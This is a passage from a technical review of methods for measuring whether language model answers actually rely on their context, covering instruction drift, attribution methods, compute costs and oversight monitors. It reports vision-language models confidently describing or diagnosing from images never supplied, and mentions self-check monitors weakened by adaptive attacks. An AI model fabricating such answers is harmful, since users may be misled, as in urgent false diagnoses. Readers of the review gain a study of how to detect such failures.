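The usual explanation for fading is that the system prompt gets less attention as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues (2024) found that attention to the system prompt stayed almost level within a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Their example came from one attention head in LLaMA2-7B, a much smaller model than the one whose drift they had measured. They acknowledged showing only that drift and lower attention occur together. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which summarises later work, still presents attention decay as a hypothesis about that result.

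To test the explanation, Li and colleagues forced the model to attend more to the system prompt. Their method, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. The model followed the prompt better but lost some accuracy on a general knowledge test. For a similar loss of accuracy, repeating the system prompt worked better in the later rounds, where fading is worst.

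They also tried classifier-free guidance, which, like context-aware decoding, exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes to the next word. This worked very well in the first round but not in long conversations. Perhaps the system prompt made less difference later in a conversation, which left less to exaggerate. If so, a with-and-without score should detect the fading, but the experiment didn't measure this.

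Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, provide broader evidence that attention affects whether a model follows instructions. They multiplied the attention weights on the instruction's tokens by a constant in every head, then rescaled all the weights to sum to 1. For example, a fivefold boost would raise an instruction's share of attention from 5% to 21%. On 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B, boosting matched or beat every alternative they tried, including giving the instruction without a boost. Too large a boost made the model neglect details in the user's request.

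These experiments are good evidence that extra attention can increase obedience. They don't prove that lost attention caused the original failures, because extra attention might help even if the failures had another cause. A better test, which neither study ran, would restore attention to exactly its first-turn level and check whether obedience also returned to its first-turn level.

Some evidence also suggests that attention is not the whole explanation. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards a requested concept at every token, so its effect should not depend on attention to a distant instruction. Yet the steering weakened over ten turns, which may mean that the model became harder to influence in general. The weakening could also reflect the method's original training, which used only single replies; training on long contexts reduced the problem.

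### Checking the output directly

For many instructions, the obvious alternative is to check the answer itself. A program can count words with very little compute and will classify all four answers in the 50-word example correctly. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) follows the common practice of using code to check "hard" constraints, such as length and format, and a language model to judge "soft" ones, such as style.

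Model judges are good but imperfect at detecting ignored instructions. Canaverde and colleagues tested four of them on answers that other models had written to either follow or violate an instruction. GPT-oss-120B detected 98.8% of the violations but marked 11.5% of the compliant answers as violations. If one answer in ten broke its instruction, about half of this judge's warnings would be false. The violations in this test were deliberate, and accidental ones may be harder to detect.

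A model can often detect that it has just broken an instruction. In the English and French test, Gemma-4-31B detected its own non-compliant answers almost perfectly, even at the distance where it always broke the rule. Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build a monitor in which the model drafts an answer, checks it against the instructions and rewrites it if necessary. Their best monitors reduced rule-breaking by 81% to 99% in Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. With GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attacks that adapted to the monitor.

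No reliance signal here has comparable results. When a breach is visible in the text, an operator should check the text first. A reliance score might still help explain the breach, for instance by showing whether the system prompt had lost influence, in which case a reminder might help. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit in the second and third turns, and a reminder at the fourth restored compliance.

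### Breaches that the text doesn't show

A user who sees only the final answer would not notice if a model ignored an instruction about how to reason. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports that reasoning models follow instructions less reliably in their reasoning than in their answers. When told to reason in JSON (a data format) or only in capital letters, every model tested failed completely. An operator who can see the reasoning could check for such failures with a program, without a reliance score.

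Reliance scores are more useful when an instruction limits what the model may consider. Suppose the airline tells its assistant not to consider a customer's nationality when deciding on refunds. A biased refusal could cite the same policy as a fair one, so reading it might not reveal the bias. The airline could change the nationality in the request and compare the probability of a refusal before and after. If the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.55, the assistant is probably breaking the rule.

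This test scores the forbidden information rather than the instruction, so a score near zero is desirable. It can still miss a breach if the customer's name or address also suggests a nationality, just as removing one copy of a repeated fact can hide reliance on it. None of these studies tried such a test on a live system.

A score could also show that a prohibition is weakening before the model breaks it. If the probability of revealing an access code rises from 0.001 to 0.20 during a conversation, the text may still look normal. For rules with no single forbidden phrase, the airline could copy the conversation, add a test question and check the reply, as Li and colleagues did in 2024. That would show whether the assistant still follows the rule before a customer tests it.

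## Does the test work for images and for reasoning?

An image is part of the context, so researchers can delete, blur or swap it much as they would a document. These tests show that models often answer questions about images they never received. In reasoning tasks, the effect of removing a clue is harder to interpret because a model can sometimes work out the missing clue from the others.

### How a model can answer without looking

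A model that reads images usually has an encoder that turns the image into vectors and a language model that processes those vectors along with the question. The language model may have learned from text that stop signs are red, or that the answer to most questions about fractures is "no", and can use these patterns to answer without the image.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate how little ordinary training discourages this. Training penalises a model by the negative log-probability of the correct answer, which is called the loss. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best possible model that uses it, and the difference is

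extra loss = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here A is the answer, Q is the question, V is the image and H is entropy. For an ideal model, this is also the average difference between the answer's log probability with the image and without it. Suppose an X-ray always shows whether there is a fracture, and the answer is "no" for 90% of X-rays. Ignoring the image then adds 0.33 nats to the loss. If the answer is "no" for 99% of them, ignoring the image adds only 0.06 nats.

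Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't determine how the model responds in those cases. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had received the most likely image for the question. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on ordinary images and questions, the share of blank or wrong images it treated as supporting the question rose from 45% to 96%. Part of that rise may come from a change in answer style. Just instructing the original model to answer directly raised the share to 90%, perhaps because a short answer leaves no room to mention that the image is blank.

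Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this behaviour the mirage effect in *Mirage*. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions about images, without the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from scans and photographs that were not supplied, repeating each request 200 times. Overall, it diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings or refused. A user whose image failed to upload could therefore receive an urgent diagnosis.

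### Correct answers without the image

Models can answer some questions about images correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues found that four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing.

This overstates how much the models could answer from prior knowledge, because guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice questions. On one medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, or about two-thirds as much. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. After subtracting 20 points from both scores, the score without images is about half the score with them. Some questions also include a written description of the case. A model that uses this description is still relying on the input, so low image reliance doesn't necessarily mean high prior reliance.

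In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the frontier models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions must reveal a lot about the answers. This is a flaw in the benchmark as much as in the models, since even a model that can read X-rays could exploit the wording.

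The result also depends on how researchers remove the image. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when it was given the question alone. Researchers who tell the model that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how well it can answer without the image.

### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI ran a similar test on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, by deleting all the images and measuring how often the models gave deceptive answers. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results, and the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds figures for two later models. The table covers the reasoning version of each model.

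| Model | Prompts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | All | 87% |
| GPT-5 | All | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Lenient output rules | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | Strict output rules | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Lenient output rules | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | Strict output rules | 88.8% |

The exact figure for o3 is 86.7%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. GPT-5's rate may be low partly because OpenAI had trained it on requests with missing content and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

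OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's poor result partly to rules such as "Only output an integer", which leave the model no way to object. That fits the gap between 54% and 88.8%, but not the rise from 34.1% to 54% under lenient rules. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the first card reports responses classified as deceptive, while the later one describes counting any attempt to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) does not report a missing-image rate among its baseline safety evaluations.

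These rates describe what models do when there is no image. They don't mean that o3 ignored 87% of the images it did receive, because a model could read charts carefully and still invent a chart when it isn't given one.

### Detecting answers that the image doesn't support

Asadi and colleagues propose comparing a model's outputs with and without the image while the system is running. They argue that a system isn't using its images if removing them doesn't meaningfully change its outputs. That inference is reasonable across many varied questions, but not for a single answer. As with the passport question, a model that examined an X-ray and found no fracture could score as close to zero as one that ignored the X-ray.

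They also describe a companion study of heart imaging, in which a system that made such comparisons produced no mirages and kept its diagnostic accuracy. The system also rephrased questions and checked different kinds of input against each other, so the result doesn't show how well image removal works on its own.

Swapping the image gives a harder test. Ahmed and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B each of 1,000 questions with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model answered as if the image supported the question for 74% of the black images, 38% of the same-kind images and 24% of the different-kind images. The rates for wrong images are lower partly because the researchers did not count responses that described what the wrong image showed.

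Such responses would be a problem for a reliance alarm, because a model that carefully reads another patient's X-ray relies heavily on its input, as does a model that answers from last year's accounts. To catch this mistake, a detector has to check whether the image matches the question.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, do so with CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. Their method divides the image into patches, compares each patch with the question at every layer of CLIP's image encoder, and averages the ten best matches in each layer. It then computes

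score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late similarity + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

The final similarity compares the whole image with the question. The late similarity is the average match in the later half of the layers, the gain is the late similarity minus the average match in the earlier half, and the slope is the trend in the match across all layers. The assumption is that relevant details become more prominent as CLIP processes a suitable image.

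Miah and colleagues tested 14 models on inputs, three-quarters of which had blank or unrelated images. With ordinary prompts, mirages made up 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases, out of a possible 75%. The detector reduced this to 7.5%, so about one in ten unsuitable images still got through. But it doesn't measure reliance, so it can't show whether the answering model used a suitable image. They also tried a measure based on attention to relevant parts of the image, but found it too unreliable to use alone.

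Detectors can also reject many good images. Ahmed and colleagues compared eight published detectors with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that they had trained to decline unsuitable images. These are results for the two strongest detectors and the trained model:

| Method | Mirages on unsuitable images | Suitable images refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Image–question match, using SigLIP (similar to CLIP) | 6.0% | 25.8% |
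| Probe on the model's activations | 5.4% | 38.2% |
| Model trained to decline | 6.0% | 29.2% |

If only one image in 100 were unsuitable, at least 96% of refusals by the SigLIP detector would be false alarms. The trained model refused a slightly larger number of suitable images but gave correct answers for more of them (45% compared with 38%).

*Mirage Probes* (2026) also uses a model's activations, and reports that linear probes could identify mirages in two open models even with an image present. The results suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model behaves as if it had an internal picture of something absent. In the other, it answers from patterns in text. When Ahmed and colleagues used these probes as a detector, 13.1% of unsuitable images still led to an unsupported answer, according to a judge that saw only the responses.

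Strengthening the link to the image did not by itself prevent mirages. When Ahmed and colleagues trained only the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, so that it could match questions with their images, mirages on unsuitable images rose from 45% to 73%. Teaching the model to decline worked far better, and its refusals depended on what was visible. Its refusal rate rose from 29% to 63% as the researchers blurred suitable images. But this training did not improve results on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on visual details, so a model that has learned not to describe missing images may still make mistakes about the images it is given.

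### Deleting one clue from a puzzle

For some reasoning tasks, researchers can work out in advance which part of the context an answer needs. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives phrases or sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to infer the rules and translate new examples.

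They looked for words that are needed for a question but occur in only one example. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, *hoti* ("is") appears only in the third example, and two questions depend on it. For each example, they counted the questions that would lose a necessary word if that example were deleted, and then deleted the example with the highest count. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one indispensable example.

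Majmudar and Filatova told three models to use only the information provided and to answer "N/A" if it was insufficient. The scores below count "N/A" as a wrong answer.

| Model | Score on original puzzles | Score after targeted deletion | Puzzles refused only after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 66.2% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.6% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 29.3% | 11 |

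Claude's 11 refusals do not show that it noticed the missing information, because it refused almost as many puzzles (10) after a random example was deleted. The small drops in score are less surprising, since most questions in a puzzle don't need the deleted example. If a deletion affects two questions out of ten, the score can drop by at most 20 points.

Gemini also judged whether the original answers could still be derived from the shortened puzzles. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90%.

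Majmudar and Filatova consider this hard to reconcile with reasoning from the examples, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. In 14 of the 21 puzzles, the score did not change. A model that solves seven out of ten questions will still score seven if the deletion affects only two of the three it got wrong. In the other seven puzzles, the score rose, but each model attempted each version only once, so chance may explain some of the increases.

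Solvers may also be able to infer a missing word. If a puzzle includes the word for "dog" and shows how to form plurals, a solver can often work out "dogs" without seeing it. GPT-5.4 judged only 23 of the 46 supposedly broken puzzles to be unsolvable. The models may also have seen the puzzles in training, since the organisers published them between 2010 and 2025. Majmudar and Filatova do not claim to separate memory from inference.

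The test is more informative for individual questions than for whole puzzles. If a model correctly uses *hoti* after the only example containing it is removed, the word must have come from somewhere other than the examples. This is direct evidence about that one answer, but it doesn't show whether the model remembered the puzzle, knew Pali or made a lucky guess.

### Replacing familiar names

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced real facts with invented ones, rather than removing information, and kept the reasoning the same. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten fictitious versions of each text, with new names, dates and numbers. Rules kept the texts consistent, so if a real article divided 14 casualties into 9 injured and 5 dead, the invented figures also had to add up.

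All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions when the correct answer changed with the text. Accuracy on reasoning questions fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop on any one type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inferences that didn't mainly involve arithmetic or dates. Accuracy also fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points on questions that only required finding a stated fact, so the effect isn't specific to reasoning.

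Only three of the nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions when the correct answer stayed the same in the fictitious text. This makes it less likely that the result occurred because invented names make a text harder to follow, though those were different questions and may have been easier.

When the models answered fictitious reasoning questions incorrectly, only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers, depending on the model, matched the real-world answer from the original article. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that memory affects reasoning in a more complex way than simple recall. The prior seems to have helped the models with familiar texts without replacing the context in unfamiliar ones.

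However, the low rate doesn't show that models rarely recall answers when they read the real articles. A text about an invented space programme contains few cues that would prompt a model to answer about Apollo. Texts that mix real and invented facts would be a better test for copying, because they keep some of these cues. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the facts, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered. This suggests that the remaining real facts interfered with reading the invented ones.

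These are averages, and the effect on any one answer may be small or absent. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on real texts and 92.3% on fictitious ones, but these scores do not show which correct answers depended on memory. To investigate a particular answer, an operator could change the names and figures in its source and ask again several times. Repeated failures would suggest that the original answer depended on familiar facts, while success would show only that the model could answer without them.

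### The model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes part of the input for the final answer. Methods such as AT2 can therefore score its sentences as they score sentences from a document. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 in writing and then answers 408. If the answer has probability 0.99 after the reasoning and 0.60 without it, the reasoning adds 0.5 nats. A near-zero score would again be ambiguous.

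Reasoning that looks sound is not evidence that the model used it to reach its answer. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable differences between models' reasoning about absent images and their reasoning about real ones. Even their small text-only model wrote convincing explanations of X-rays.

More reasoning did not remove the effect of familiar facts in MemoReason either. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one of which reasons before answering. On reasoning questions, the version that reasons first was 15.0 points more accurate than the other with real texts and 12.6 points more accurate with fictitious ones, so the gap between the two kinds of text grew slightly. GPT-OSS-20B had a gap of 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points at high effort, but the increase was not statistically significant.

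*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) tests how much models' answers depend on written reasoning and how much on recall. It inserted misleading cues into models' reasoning, and separately trained models to remember wrong answers. If the final answer follows a misleading cue, it depends on the written reasoning. If the model gives the implanted answer even though its reasoning points elsewhere, recall has overridden the reasoning. The paper reports that both influences operate at the same time, and that their relative strength varies with subject, model size and training method.

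An operator can check a single answer by changing a step in the written reasoning and seeing whether the final answer changes. Implanting a false memory isn't practical here because it requires retraining, which produces a different model and may alter more than one fact. Experiments with implanted memories can show how strongly recall tends to influence a type of model, but not whether recall determined the answer a customer has just received.

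## What does the measurement cost at run time?

Suppose a model writes a 50-token answer from a context of 100 sentences. Measuring its reliance on the whole context takes one extra forward pass. Leave-one-out scores take 100 extra passes, and a ContextCite fit takes about 32. Average attention and probes take none because they use values the model already computes as it writes.

These counts understate the differences, because the passes vary in length. If the question and each sentence have 30 tokens, a full pass covers 3,080 tokens. For the whole-context test, software can record the answer's probability with the context as the model writes, so the extra pass covers only the question and the answer. That is 80 tokens, less than 3% of a full pass. A leave-one-out pass covers 99 of the 100 sentences. A ContextCite pass covers about half of them, so its 32 passes cover about as much text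 as 16 full ones.

Each pass gives a probability for every token of the answer, so one set of ablations is enough to score each sentence of the answer separately. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that the passes can also run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

The compute required rises quickly for agents. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an output back through a conversation by applying an attribution method repeatedly. With ContextCite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, repeated application found 85.7% of the true sources, compared with 41.6% for a single application. But each application took 64 passes over the conversation, so five applications would take 320.

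### Why scoring is faster than writing

A model writes one token at a time, so a 50-token answer takes 50 steps, and the processor has to load the model's weights from memory at each step. Once the answer exists, the model can process all its tokens in a single pass.

Liu and colleagues report that writing an answer on HotpotQA took an average of 18 GPU-seconds (one GPU-second is one graphics processor working for one second). Their fastest approximation of leave-one-out scores was 30 times faster than writing the answer and more than 300 times faster than exact scoring. If both speedups describe the same setting, exact scoring took roughly ten times as long as writing the answer. The contexts had about 41 sentences, so each exact scoring pass would have taken about a quarter of the time needed to write the answer.

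Reading is also cheaper than writing at commercial prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The example answer would cost about 3 cents, excluding any reasoning tokens. OpenAI does not offer scoring of existing answers at the input price for this model. If it did, the whole-context test would add less than a tenth of a cent, ContextCite about 50 cents and leave-one-out about $3.

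Le and colleagues report that RePCS added less than 4.7% to the response time on an Nvidia T4 GPU. That is plausible for one scoring pass. But they describe a second decode, which implies that the model writes a second answer. So small an increase would then be harder to explain, unless the model generates both answers in parallel and uses each loading of the weights for both.

### How AttriBoT reduces the cost

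AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores with several shortcuts. Liu and colleagues estimate that a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations per token. For n sentences of T tokens each, exact leave-one-out scoring takes n passes, each over n − 1 sentences, or about 2PTn(n − 1) operations.

The first shortcut reuses cached activations. As a model processes text, it stores vectors for each token that later tokens can attend to. These vectors depend only on earlier text, so the ones for sentences 1 to 59 can be reused when sentence 60 is removed. On average, this saves half the work. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times, and the scores changed only by rounding errors.

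The second shortcut scores whole paragraphs, keeps the most influential ones and then scores only their sentences. For a text with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, AttriBoT might make ten passes to score the paragraphs and keep the top two. It would then make 20 passes over only the remaining 20 sentences, removing a different one each time.

The third has a smaller model from the same family score the large model's answer. Alternatively, the small model can choose the most influential sentences for the large model to score again.

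The table applies the formulas to 100 sentences and a 70-billion-parameter model. P′ is the size of the small model (8 billion parameters here), H is the number of sentences per paragraph (10), β is the share of paragraphs kept (0.2) and α is the share of sentences kept (0.1). The third column gives the work as the number of sentences the large model could read with the same amount of computation.

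| Method | Operations | Sentences read | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 2PTn(n − 1) | 9,900 | 1 |
| Cached activations | PTn(n − 1) | 4,950 | 2 |
| Paragraphs first | 2PTn[(β² + 1/H)n − β − 1] | 1,280 | 7.7 |
| Small model only | 2P′Tn(n − 1) | 1,131 | 8.8 |
| Small model, then large model | 2PTn[(α² + P′/P)n − α − P′/P] | 1,221 | 8.1 |

Many of these speedups multiply when combined. For example, scoring paragraphs first with a 1-billion-parameter model would in theory be about 540 times faster than exact scoring, even without the cache.

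### What accuracy is lost

Every shortcut except caching can miss influential sentences. A paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so paragraph scores are usually a good guide to where the influential sentences are. But if one sentence raises the answer's probability and another in the same paragraph lowers it by as much, AttriBoT may discard both.

On HotpotQA, sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from Llama-3.1-70B, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept ten sentences, they included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores in the large model. The large model cannot recover the other 15% because it never scores them.

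Liu and colleagues report that a 300-fold speed-up lowers mean average precision by 10%. Mean average precision is higher when the important sentences are nearer the top of the ranking. However, they measured this drop against sentences that people had marked as important. They say that AttriBoT agrees better with those human labels than with the large model's own scores, so the loss of attribution faithfulness is probably larger.

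A small model also creates a problem for a low-reliance alarm because it usually stores fewer facts. Suppose both models give the passport answer a probability of about 0.90 with the policy page, but without it the large model gives 0.88 and the small model 0.30. The small model's score is 1.1 nats, which suggests that the page mattered, although the page barely changed the large model's probability. This can happen even when the sentence rankings are highly correlated.

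### An algorithm whose cost does not depend on context length

AttriBoT's accuracy has no mathematical guarantee. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove one for an algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out scores. If ε is the permitted error, the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to

√log(1/ε) / ε

This formula does not include context length. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 2.3 times as many evaluations, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many.

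The algorithm gives each part of the context a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed). Weights in between reduce the attention that part gets. This makes the answer's log-probability a smooth function of the weights, so a Taylor series can approximate it. One backward pass gives the first-order coefficients, which are the gradients. Removing a part is a large change, so the higher-order terms matter too. But for a context with 100 parts, the series has 10,000 second-order coefficients and a million third-order ones.

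Fortunately, a leave-one-out score needs only the coefficients that involve a single part. Random measurements can isolate these. Suppose two parts have this table of second-order coefficients:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Part 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Part 2** | 1 | 2 |

The algorithm needs only the 3 and the 2, not the interactions between the parts. Multiplying the table by the direction (1, 1) gives (4, 3), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −1). If we multiply each result by its direction, entry by entry, we get (4, 3) and (2, 1). The interactions cancel when we average these, which leaves (3, 2). The algorithm gets such products without computing the whole table, by measuring how the gradient changes in a random direction. Liaw and colleagues call each measurement a sketch. They use random complex numbers so the method also works for higher-order terms.

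The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability:

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ, for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1

Here T⁽ʳ⁾ contains all the coefficients of order r, and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If B is 4, the second-order terms have a total size of at most α(4)/16 and the third-order terms at most α(4)/64. The algorithm can therefore ignore very high orders. The limit α must also not grow with context length, so only a few parts can have large higher-order effects, however many parts there are. The algorithm uses the sketches to find these parts and measures their effects by removing them. The error is then at most ε · α(4), with high probability.

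Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm limited to the same kinds of measurement can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The proof uses random tables like the one above. If the algorithm makes too few measurements, many diagonal entries are still random, so it can only guess them. The bound doesn't apply to methods that exploit the model's internal structure.

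The practical benefit is uncertain. For a permitted error of 1/16 and a 99% chance of success, the settings in the proof require more than 13,000 sketches, so removing parts one at a time would take less computation for any context with fewer parts than sketches. Settings like these are often much more conservative than necessary, so fewer sketches may be enough, but each sketch also takes more computation than a forward pass.

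The experiment does little to settle the question. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 12 short news items, including one about a ceramic coating that turns blue when heated, and asked about the colour. They measured that item's effect by removing it, then sketched the other 11, with eight sketches in each of 128 trials. The coefficients shrank over the four orders measured, as stability requires, but this check excluded the only item containing the answer. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and acknowledge that removing each item directly may be faster with so few items.

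### What commercial interfaces provide

Removal methods change the prompt and then measure the probability of an existing answer. Anyone running an open-weight model can compute this, but commercial interfaces give more limited access to probabilities. OpenAI describes log-probabilities as optional data returned "with assistant messages", which appears to mean only text that the model has just written. An airline could see how likely "45 days" was with the policy page in the prompt, but could not remove the page and get the probability of the same answer.

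For a very short answer, the airline could ask again without the page and look for "45" among the alternative tokens. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported getting 20 alternatives per token from GPT-5.4 but having trouble with the same request to GPT-5.4 mini. Twenty alternatives would not be enough to calculate RePCS exactly, because its formula uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary, even though Le and colleagues call it a "black-box" method.

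Many newer commercial models provide no probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Google has also restricted access to log-probabilities. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. The developer J_Kvt later found that they worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). A reply on Google's forum confirmed that the change was intentional for the 3.X models.

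An operator can still have an open model score a commercial model's answer, as Bouke did. But if the operator can't read the reasoning the commercial model produced before answering, the open model lacks part of the text that led to the answer.

Attention scores, gradients, probes and sketches are practical only for open-weight models and for companies monitoring models that they run themselves.

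### Why fast software discards attention weights

Even an operator with full access may not have the attention weights. For a text of 3,000 tokens, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B could produce about 9 billion weights. Storing them at two bytes each would take 18 gigabytes, more than the model itself takes. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, therefore works in small blocks and doesn't store the full set.

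AT2 needs only the attention weights from the answer's tokens to the context, about 150 million for a 50-token answer. It can recompute them from the model's activations, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this more than eight times as fast as a backward pass.

### Waiting for the finished answer

Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it. A monitor that scores finished answers must either hold back the text or risk showing the user something it later flags. The delay may be tolerable for short answers, but for a long report the user could wait a minute or more before seeing anything.

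Scoring each sentence as soon as the model finishes it would shorten the wait. The operator could also run a second copy of the model, without the documents, alongside the first and compare the probabilities token by token. This avoids most of the delay but loses the speed of scoring a finished answer in one pass. A probe on the first generated token gives the earliest warning but can't detect a mistake that arises later in the answer.

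The delay matters less when the output triggers an action. The airline could show an answer immediately but wait for the score before paying a refund.

### A cheap test before a costly one

An operator can also run a test that needs little compute on every answer, and a more compute-intensive test only on the answers the first test flags. AttriBoT does something similar when it uses a small model to choose which sentences the large model will score.

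Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are unfaithful. A cheap test catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the faithful answers, so it passes on 120 unfaithful answers and 980 faithful ones. A costly test then catches 90% of the unfaithful answers it sees and wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones. If the two tests make independent errors, the results are:

| | Costly test on every answer | Both tests |
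|---|---|---|
| Answers that get the costly test | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| Unfaithful answers caught | 180 | 108 |
| False alarms | 490 | 49 |

Using both tests cuts the compute-intensive work by 89% and false alarms by 90%, but misses 72 more unfaithful answers. The operator could catch more by lowering the threshold of the less compute-intensive test, but this would use more compute.

The second test should also add information that the first lacks. If removing the whole context barely changes an answer's probability, scoring the context's sentences separately will probably add little. It would be better to have a reader compare the answer with the documents, or to change a fact in the documents and ask again. ContextCite is more useful when reliance is high, because it can identify the sentence that the model may have misread. It would never run on those answers if the first test passed on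 only low-reliance ones.

The table compares the methods for one answer and a context of 100 sentences.

| Method | Extra work | Access needed | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-context log difference | 1 short pass | Probability of an existing answer | Influence of the whole context |
| RePCS | 1 short pass, or a second answer | Probabilities of all possible tokens | Change in the model's predictions |
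| Leave-one-out | 100 passes | Probability of an existing answer | Effect of removing each sentence |
| AttriBoT, paragraphs first | About 30 passes through a smaller model | Probability of an existing answer, from a related model | Approximate effect of removing each sentence in the top paragraphs |
| ContextCite | About 32 passes | Probability of an existing answer | A weight for each sentence |
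| Sketching | Depends on the permitted error | Model weights and gradients | Estimated effect of removing each sentence |
| Gradients | 1 backward pass | Model weights | Sensitivity to small changes |
| Average attention | None if the software keeps the attention weights | Attention weights | Attention to each sentence |
| AT2, after training | None, or less than half a pass to recompute attention | Attention weights or activations | Predicted influence of each sentence |
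| Probe, after training | None | Activations | Whether the answer came from the context or memory |

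## Does it work as an oversight monitor?

A detector can do well on a benchmark and still be a poor monitor. Benchmarks contain many bad outputs because researchers need enough of them to test a detector. In everyday use, bad outputs may be much rarer and may not resemble those in the benchmark. Someone also has to decide what to do about each alarm.

### When failures are rare

Suppose the airline's assistant produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. A monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and raises false alarms on 5% of the good ones. That makes 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms (15%) are right. The share depends heavily on how common failures are:

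| Bad outputs in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The monitor's AUROC is the same in all three rows. With 100 bad outputs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct.

The monitor could still help the airline choose which outputs to review. Employees would find 90 bad outputs among the 585 it flagged, compared with about six if they checked 585 at random. But if the monitor blocked outputs automatically, it would block more than five good ones for every bad one. Some real detectors are much less accurate. If RePCS were set to catch 95% of the airline's bad outputs, fewer than 3% of the outputs it flagged would be bad.

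Systems that take many actions per task make the problem worse. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each action, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 64% of harmless 20-action tasks at least once.

### High reliance on the wrong input

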